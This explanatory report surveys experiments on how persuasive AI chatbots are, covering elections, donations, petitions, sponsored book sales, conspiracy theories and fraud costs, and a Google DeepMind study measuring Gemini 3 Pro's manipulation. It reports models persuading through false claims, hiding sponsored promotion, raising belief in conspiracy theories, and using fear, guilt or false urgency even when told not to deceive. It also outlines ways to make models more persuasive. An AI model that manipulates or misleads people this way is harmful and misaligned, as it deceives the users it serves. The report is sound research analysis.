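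Coaching helped the debaters less than one might expect. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims. The AI's lead over them narrowed by about a third, from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second, but their own improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.6 in the table pools several experiments, so it isn't comparable with the 4.1.

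Current models seem to be more persuasive than a typical person, at least in text, which puts them above the Medium level on the persuasion scale that OpenAI has since dropped. The High level meant being able to sway a national election, and no experiment of this kind could show that a model had reached it.

### Real money

People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a model that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

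Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The model raised more partly because it persuaded about six more people in every hundred to give something, and partly because those who gave donated more.

The result makes it harder to argue that participants in the other three experiments were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. It is weaker evidence about decisions involving large sums, because the participants were giving away a pound they had just received.

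### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the models' lead, so in the second experiment they slowed down some of the models, which waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words.

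The slowed models lost their lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). People exchanged about as many messages with the slowed models as with the fast ones, so shorter conversations do not explain the change. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to fast or slowed models, this is good evidence that speed and message length together cause the lead.

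The researchers' explanation of why speed and length matter has three steps:

1. A model that writes quickly and at length can fit more factual claims into a conversation. The fast models made about 37 claims that a fact-checker could look up, and the slowed ones about 12.
2. People come away feeling that they have heard stronger arguments and learned more. On 100-point scales, both ratings were about 12 points lower for the slowed models. Ratings of how far people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points.
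3. People who have heard more claims change their opinions more.

The evidence for the third step is a correlation across 13 groups of conversations, such as those with ordinary people, coached debaters or a particular model. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between models and people.

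The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effects less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relationship with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

This strong correlation rests on 13 averages, and a high R² is easier to get from averages than from individuals. More importantly, the researchers never changed the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so the correlation does not prove that claims caused the effect. Slowing a model also removes explanations and examples and gives the reader more time to think of objections, and any of these changes could explain part of the effect. The number of claims did predict the effect better than the number of words, which supports the researchers' account. Even if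 the number of claims matters, it is unclear why. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

One comparison within the second experiment fits the account poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54 per cent, implying a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed models made about 12 claims but were no more persuasive than the debaters. The debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or the debaters must have been doing something else that counting claims doesn't measure.

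Telling a model to use more information does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared such a prompt with a plain request to persuade. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was clearly less persuasive with the information prompt, winning over about 13 people in every hundred instead of 17, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better with it. The number of claims is therefore a plausible main cause of the models' lead, but not an established one.

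### Size, training, prompts and personal data

A regulator would also want to predict which models will be persuasive before anyone tests them. The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models.

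Larger models are only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, or 1.8 among models that the researchers had given identical further training. Among models that companies had finished training by their own methods, the estimate was too uncertain to establish a relationship.

Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training, can affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, in August 2024 and March 2025, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Researchers estimated that matching that gain by increasing size alone would take about 160 times the computation.

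The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable effect. In a second method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

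This is a problem for rules based on computation. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirteenth of the EU's threshold, so the threshold would not cover it. The problem is smaller than it looks, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. Anyone copying the method would need a good model for judging replies, and many conversations to train it on, as well as the small model.

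How persuasive the models were depended partly on their prompts. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens.

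Models became only slightly more persuasive when they tailored arguments to personal data, a practice many people fear. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They saw no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the much larger British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The results on tailoring cover data about a person's background and politics, and are weak evidence about a chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year.

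More persuasion often came with less accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent with other prompts to 62 per cent with the information prompt. But the inaccuracy does not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model that produces as many claims as it can runs out of true ones.

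Combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personal data would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate. A company selling persuasion could build a similar system without training a larger model.

### Voters, adverts and quizzes

People may hold opinions on rent control or rail fares fairly loosely, so a model that changes those opinions may not change their choice between candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could influence that choice in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

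In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. That is roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*). In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told AFP that about one in ten people in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, but added that voting intentions are not the same as votes (Vanguard, 2025, *AI chatbots can influence voters*).

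The smaller American effect may reflect how much people already knew and felt about Trump. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments about facts again worked well, persuading people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities did. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims, despite instructions to be truthful. Rand attributed the difference to patterns in their training text.

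The comparison with adverts combines new and old results from experiments with different participants and questions. Chen and colleagues compared models and adverts directly, on whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge residents. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by about 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a model raised it by about 20. An earlier experiment with the older Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between model and advert, so newer models may well be more persuasive. But the comparison favours the models, because a seven-turn conversation holds someone's attention for far longer than a short advert, and a campaign would also care about the cost of getting that attention.

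When a model persuades people on a matter of opinion, it is hard to tell whether they end up better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. They paid quiz takers for right answers, and paid human persuaders whenever a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. When the persuader argued for the right answers, quiz takers scored 82 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78 per cent with a human. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, they scored 55 per cent with Claude and 62 per cent with a human. Claude was therefore better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading people. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than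 humans overall, though it was better at misleading.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people followed its advice, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question and did not last through the quiz. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who were confident that Claude was wrong and kept to the right answer followed its advice less from then on, while doing the same with a human persuader made no noticeable difference. This suggests that people can learn to distrust a model if they have some way to notice its mistakes, which people who discuss tax policy with a chatbot often lack.

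Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to its frequent use of words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in their 2026 data and found that their models used such words less often than people did but were still more persuasive. Confident language may help in a short quiz but not explain why models persuade in general.

### How long the effect lasts

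In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part in their four experiments. From the first three, 2,782 people answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

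About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what people gave.

Unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered, but its results fit what other researchers have found over shorter periods. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Rand put the figure at about a third for the American voters. After five to ten months, about 15 per cent remained.

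A small effect that lasts for months is some evidence that people really changed their minds, since those who were only humouring the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer so much later. But its small size weakens the claim that one conversation durably changes what people believe. Even a brief effect could be enough for someone who wants a donation today or a vote tomorrow. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, which matters more as people come to use chatbots daily.

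### Volunteers, text and strangers

All these participants had volunteered, and most were paid. They read long messages to the end because that was the task, whereas people at home can stop reading at any point. People who would never join an online survey may react differently to a machine that argues about politics. Many participants also had no particular reason to distrust their conversation partner. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes conversations in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the view that most economists share. It was less successful when they saw it as politically biased.

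Writing suits a model better than speech does. If the model's lead depends on producing 294 words in under a second, much of it might disappear in a phone call, where reading those words aloud takes about two minutes. Debaters and canvassers normally speak, but here they had to work without their voices, their faces or any sense of how the listener was reacting. The chat software slowed them further by stopping everyone from pasting in text and stopping human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers did this to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign worker would have prepared answers to paste.

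The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so none of these experiments compared a model with someone the listener already knew, such as a doctor or friend who can draw on years of trust.

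## Whether persuasion by models causes harm at scale

A model that moves opinion by 13 points in a paid survey may change hardly any votes nationwide if most people ignore its first message.

### From one conversation to an election

A rough estimate of the votes a model changes is the number of people it reaches, multiplied by the share who have a conversation with it, the share of those who switch sides, and the share of switchers who keep their new choice until polling day. The votes the campaign would have won from the same people by other means must then be subtracted.

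Suppose a campaign for the US Senate has a chatbot text 2 million people who lean towards its opponent:

- 1.5 per cent of them have a conversation, which makes 30,000.
- One in 25 of those says afterwards that they will switch, which makes 1,200.
- A third of the switchers stick to it, which makes 400.
- Phone calls to the same 30,000 people would have won 100 votes anyway, which leaves 300.

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 300 switchers move it by 600. In a state where 3 million people vote, that would matter only in an extremely close race.

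The 1.5 per cent is in line with what campaigns reported in 2026. The next two numbers are David Rand's figures for American voters, reported in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). His "third" was the share of the average effect that remained after a month, so applying it to switchers is a further assumption. The 100 votes are invented. If the model were twice as persuasive, the campaign would gain another 400 votes. If instead 30 per cent of people talked to it, rather than 1.5 per cent, and the phone calls would also have won proportionally more votes, the campaign would gain another 5,700.

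Points on an attitude scale can't replace the one-in-25 figure. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 22 still votes for the opponent, while one who moves from 49 to 51 may switch. Someone who is fully persuaded may also not vote.

### Petitions

Researchers can come closer to measuring real harm by recording what people do after a conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes to a model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, that tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to a model about something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered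 a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, about 13 more people in every hundred signed after the persuasive conversation than in the control group, and in the second, about 20 more did. These figures are shares of people, whereas most persuasion studies report points. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

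The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it added the fewest signatures, 16 per hundred people, compared with 24 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

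A correlation across 8 or 15 averages is weak evidence. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 signatures per hundred, which leaves little variation for opinion change to explain. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. In an election, a model might do more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents, though voting takes more effort than filling in a web form. A developer that tests only whether its model changes opinions could also underestimate how well it gets people to act.

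### Purchases

Companies have a motive to steer people, and a chatbot can do it while appearing to give neutral advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one title from a real Kindle catalogue, which they would receive after the study. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

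| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

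The score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so a high place in the list had little effect, while the conversation had a large one. The labels lowered the figure by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. That is a problem for regulators who rely on labels to protect people from hidden advertising.

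It is less clear that anyone was worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so some people seem to have minded. The hidden promotion comes close to process harm, but the experiment is poor evidence of outcome harm, since nobody spent their own money. Customers would lose money if an insurer used the same technique to sell them an overpriced policy.

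### Conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories. They also tested how far such beliefs can rise and whether people pass them on. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

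Newer models with their normal safeguards had a larger effect on belief. When they argued for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Fact-checking software rated about 41 per cent of Claude's claims as false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's. Claude raised belief the most with the smallest share of false claims, which suggests that checking for plain falsehoods would miss much of what misleads people.

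False beliefs do more damage when people spread them. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the model argued against it. That share rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for the theory, which could be chance. If people behave this way with real posts, few of those a propagandist convinced would spread the theory themselves, so he would have to persuade people one by one.

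These beliefs were also easy to correct. In the first experiment, a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But people received this correction immediately and learned from it that the first model had misled them. Outside an experiment, people misled by a chatbot may never hear from anyone who knows what it told them.

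### Campaigns and covert operations in 2026

American campaigns used conversational models on real voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the founder of one service, Convos.ai, explained how it works. A campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the chatbot sends voters a first text and answers those who reply. The software then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for them), and the campaign can read the conversations.

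Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that his firm had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, got about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7 per 100. Santalucia also said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than the conversations in the experiments. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company that offers such a service.

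All this is good evidence that campaigns use chatbots, but it isn't evidence that the chatbots win votes. The numbers are counts of conversations, reported by campaigns and the firms that sell to them. To measure an effect, a campaign would have to compare the people it texted with similar people it didn't text. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people who sell political texting said AI would be revolutionary, while others said political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

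Political analysts and strategists interviewed after the election for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) said that adverts made with AI had made no memorable difference. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns and their allies had spent at least $187 million on them. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The analysts' assessment is expert opinion, and it doesn't rule out that those candidates would have lost by more without the adverts. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because adverts, unlike chatbots, can't respond to what a voter says.

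The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* also concludes that AI disinformation has not disrupted elections. The lack of visible disruption is a fair argument against the most alarming predictions, but a change of 600 votes in one state could go unnoticed.

The effects of covert operations are even harder to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared models with expert humans, write that influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public, citing a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse of its models. The Hindustan Times reports that VisionHeight, a cybersecurity firm, found dozens of websites, apparently written by AI, that posed as local newspapers to trick chatbots into repeating favourable political coverage. A developer can see what an operator asks its model to write, but it usually can't see how people react on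 another company's platform, so its reports are much better evidence of how models are used than of what effect they have.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Sceptics about mass persuasion think attention is harder to get than a good argument. Hackenburg and colleagues take this view seriously despite their own results, and point out that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. They also cite Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, whose 59 randomised experiments on political advertising found small effects regardless of the advert's sender, content or audience. If the best human adverts are barely more persuasive than the worst, better writing by a model would not help an advertiser much.

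*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments, with 10,417 people, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos from human campaigners. About five weeks after the first experiment, support for the policy was roughly 5 percentage points higher than in the control group. The researchers then tested three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68 with an ordinary advert on Meta's platforms, $2.64 with an advert and a $1 reward, and $2.39 through Prolific, a website for paid surveys.

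If each conversation wins 0.05 votes, the ordinary advert, at $3.68 per conversation, costs $74 per vote, and the other two methods cost $53 and $48. The researchers estimated that video adverts cost $100 per vote. Each view costs up to 5 cents, and they assumed that it wins only 0.0005 votes, 1 per cent of the effect in a survey, because people outside a survey don't have to pay attention.

The claim that chatbots are cheaper depends almost entirely on that 1 per cent, which was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals whom the researchers asked. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of a vote won by adverts to about $7. The researchers acknowledge that they did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way. Reducing it to 14 per cent would raise the chatbot's cost to about $340 to $530 per vote. Later models have beaten short adverts in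 a survey, but by far too little to close that gap.

Recruiting enough people was also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the advert reached 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes, again assuming that the chatbot works as well as it did in the survey. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet threaten democracies much more than existing campaign methods do, but expected this to change as people used chatbots more.

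### Fraud needs few victims

The limits on attention protect people less well against fraud, because a swindler doesn't have to persuade a majority and has to fool each victim only until they pay.

Suppose a fraud ring texts 2 million people and, as in the campaign example, 30,000 of them have a conversation. If one in 200 of those sends $2,000, the ring has 150 victims and $300,000. At ten minutes per conversation, human swindlers would need 5,000 hours. The computing for a model to do the same work would cost about $1,500, at the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a shortage of human workers has so far limited scams, and that persuasive models could remove that limit.

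The damage from fraud is easier to measure than the damage to an election, because victims lose a definite sum. Estimating how much models add to that damage is harder, because scammers already send millions of texts and can follow a script. None of the experiments on petitions, books, conspiracy theories or donations tested whether people would hand over their savings.

### People who already talk to a chatbot

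In the first advertising test by Chen and colleagues, each conversation cost $3.68, of which 5 cents went to computing and the rest to getting people's attention. If people are already talking to a chatbot, there is no attention to buy, and a vote would cost $1 at the same rate of persuasion.

The companies that run popular chatbots have this advantage over campaigns. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, but he is still unusual. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports Pew's finding that only 8 per cent of adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It adds that people ask chatbots factual questions, such as when the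 election is, much more often than they ask whom to vote for.

Frequent use could also prevent the effect from fading, because a person who uses the same chatbot every day may hear the same argument many times before an election. In the Senate example, if 30 per cent of the 2 million people talked to the chatbot and nobody switched back, the net gain would be 22,000 votes and the margin would move by 44,000. That would be enough to decide many close races, but the assumption that repetition would stop people from switching back is untested.

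Two campaigns with equally good models can answer each other, but not the company that supplies them both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could influence the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. But they expect cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

Campaigns are already trying to influence chatbots through what they publish online. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board near Denver who created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online election reference site, because chatbots had no information about the race. That probably left voters better informed. The fake newspapers that VisionHeight found were a dishonest use of much the same tactic.

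An audit of ChatGPT during the midterms found little sign that the supplier itself was taking sides, which is the more serious danger. Researchers at Princeton had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask the same questions through their own accounts. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people who wanted voting advice. About a week after the vote, the researchers repeated the test, this time asking whom people should have voted for. ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually favouring the Democrat, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). These results are preliminary and cover only what ChatGPT wrote, which may not have changed anyone's vote. They do show that outsiders can check a chatbot used by millions of people, at least for open endorsements. A slight bias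 would be harder to find, because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary.

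## How manipulation is tested apart from persuasion

Most persuasion experiments record whether people changed their minds and pay less attention to how the model changed them. A pensioner who moves her savings after a chatbot correctly explains the fees on her old fund has changed her mind for a good reason. If the chatbot instead invents a banking crisis to get her to move her savings, and she leaves them where they are, it has tried to manipulate her and failed. An experiment that counts only changes of mind would miss that attempt, even though it would count the honest explanation.

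Testers therefore need two measures. Efficacy is how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, by whatever means. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm. They call the efficacy measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't distinguish people the model manipulated from people it convinced with good arguments.

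### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Their study, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, measured both in the same conversations. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health separately in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

Participants began by giving their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal from their own country. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other with fewer known side effects. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

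- Some read a set of cards with short arguments that favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.
- Some had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive them.
- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

The comparison group read cards because any one-sided material sways some people. If that group had read nothing, the model's measured effect would have included changes that a leaflet could produce.

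Afterwards, participants gave their view again. Those who had started neutral or on the model's side counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. Those who had started on the other side counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint.

Each person also received two offers, one involving money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a $1 bonus on the strategy they had just chosen, with a chance of doubling or halving it. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. British and Indian participants had similar offers in their own currencies. The researchers had invented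 the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so at the end.

### Effects on beliefs and money

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% (1.39*) | 56% (1.46*) |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83*) | 49% (2.10*) |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25*) | 40% (1.34*) |
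| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% (3.53*) | 49% (4.76*) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05*) | 65% (3.44*) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38*) | 62% (1.52*) |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% (0.73*) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42*) |
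| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The number in brackets is an odds ratio, which compares each model condition with the cards. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the model given manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds of changing were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.87. Among people who read the cards, 153 changed and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. The share of people who changed sides was 65 per cent with the model and 35 per cent with the cards, so it was less than twice as high even though the odds were about 3.4 times as high.

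Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was highly effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. For strengthened views, that ranking comes largely from the cards used for comparison. With manipulative instructions, the model strengthened the views of 49 per cent of eligible people in finance and 59 per cent in health. Yet the odds ratio relative to the cards is 4.76 in finance and close to 1 in health, because the finance cards persuaded hardly anyone and the health cards persuaded many. The researchers acknowledge that the health cards, presented as focus group reviews, may have been unusually convincing. Finance does rank highest for changing sides by either measure.

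The model may also have argued badly about health. On that subject, participants who talked to the version given only a covert goal found it more repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical subjects made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The model changed what people did with real money less than it changed their opinions. It significantly raised the share who staked their bonus in the finance part of the study, but not the share who donated or bought a supplement. Even the finance result shows only that people were more willing to bet on the strategy they had just chosen, which may not have been the one the model recommended.

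Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to sign, donate and buy in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. These differences in how people responded to the task are a good reason not to rely on a British test alone. But the comparisons combine all three conditions, including people who only read cards, so they don't show that the model influenced Indians more than Britons.

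### More manipulation, much the same effect

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model read every reply that Gemini wrote in the policy experiments. It looked for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against another group
- making them doubt the people and institutions around them
- making them doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
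- false urgency.

With manipulative instructions, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies contained at least one of these manipulative techniques. With only a covert goal, 8.8 per cent did, although Gemini had not been asked to use any of them and had been told not to deceive. These are shares of replies, so the share of people who encountered a manipulative technique was higher. If such replies were spread randomly across conversations of five replies each, about 84 per cent of people in the first group and 37 per cent in the second would have received at least one.

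The model that manipulated more than three times as often was hardly more successful. In the policy experiments, the two versions differed by no more than about three percentage points on any outcome, and none of the differences was significant. Most of the models' success seems to have come from the covert goal and an ability to argue.

Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with Gemini when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number they tested. The correlations also can't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

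The study found that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy, but manipulation may still help in some cases. Manipulative instructions made the model significantly better at strengthening views in finance, and at both strengthening and changing them in health. The researchers did not count techniques there, because they had checked their automated judge only on conversations about policy. The extra success may have come from manipulation, from dropping the instruction not to deceive, or from the model being less cautious about health.

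A developer that only reads transcripts could therefore misjudge its model in either direction. If further training cut the share of manipulative replies from 30 to 9 per cent, the transcripts would show a large improvement and the model would treat its users with more respect, but it might still win over nearly as many voters for whoever instructs it. Another model might manipulate rarely, but do so at the few moments when manipulation works.

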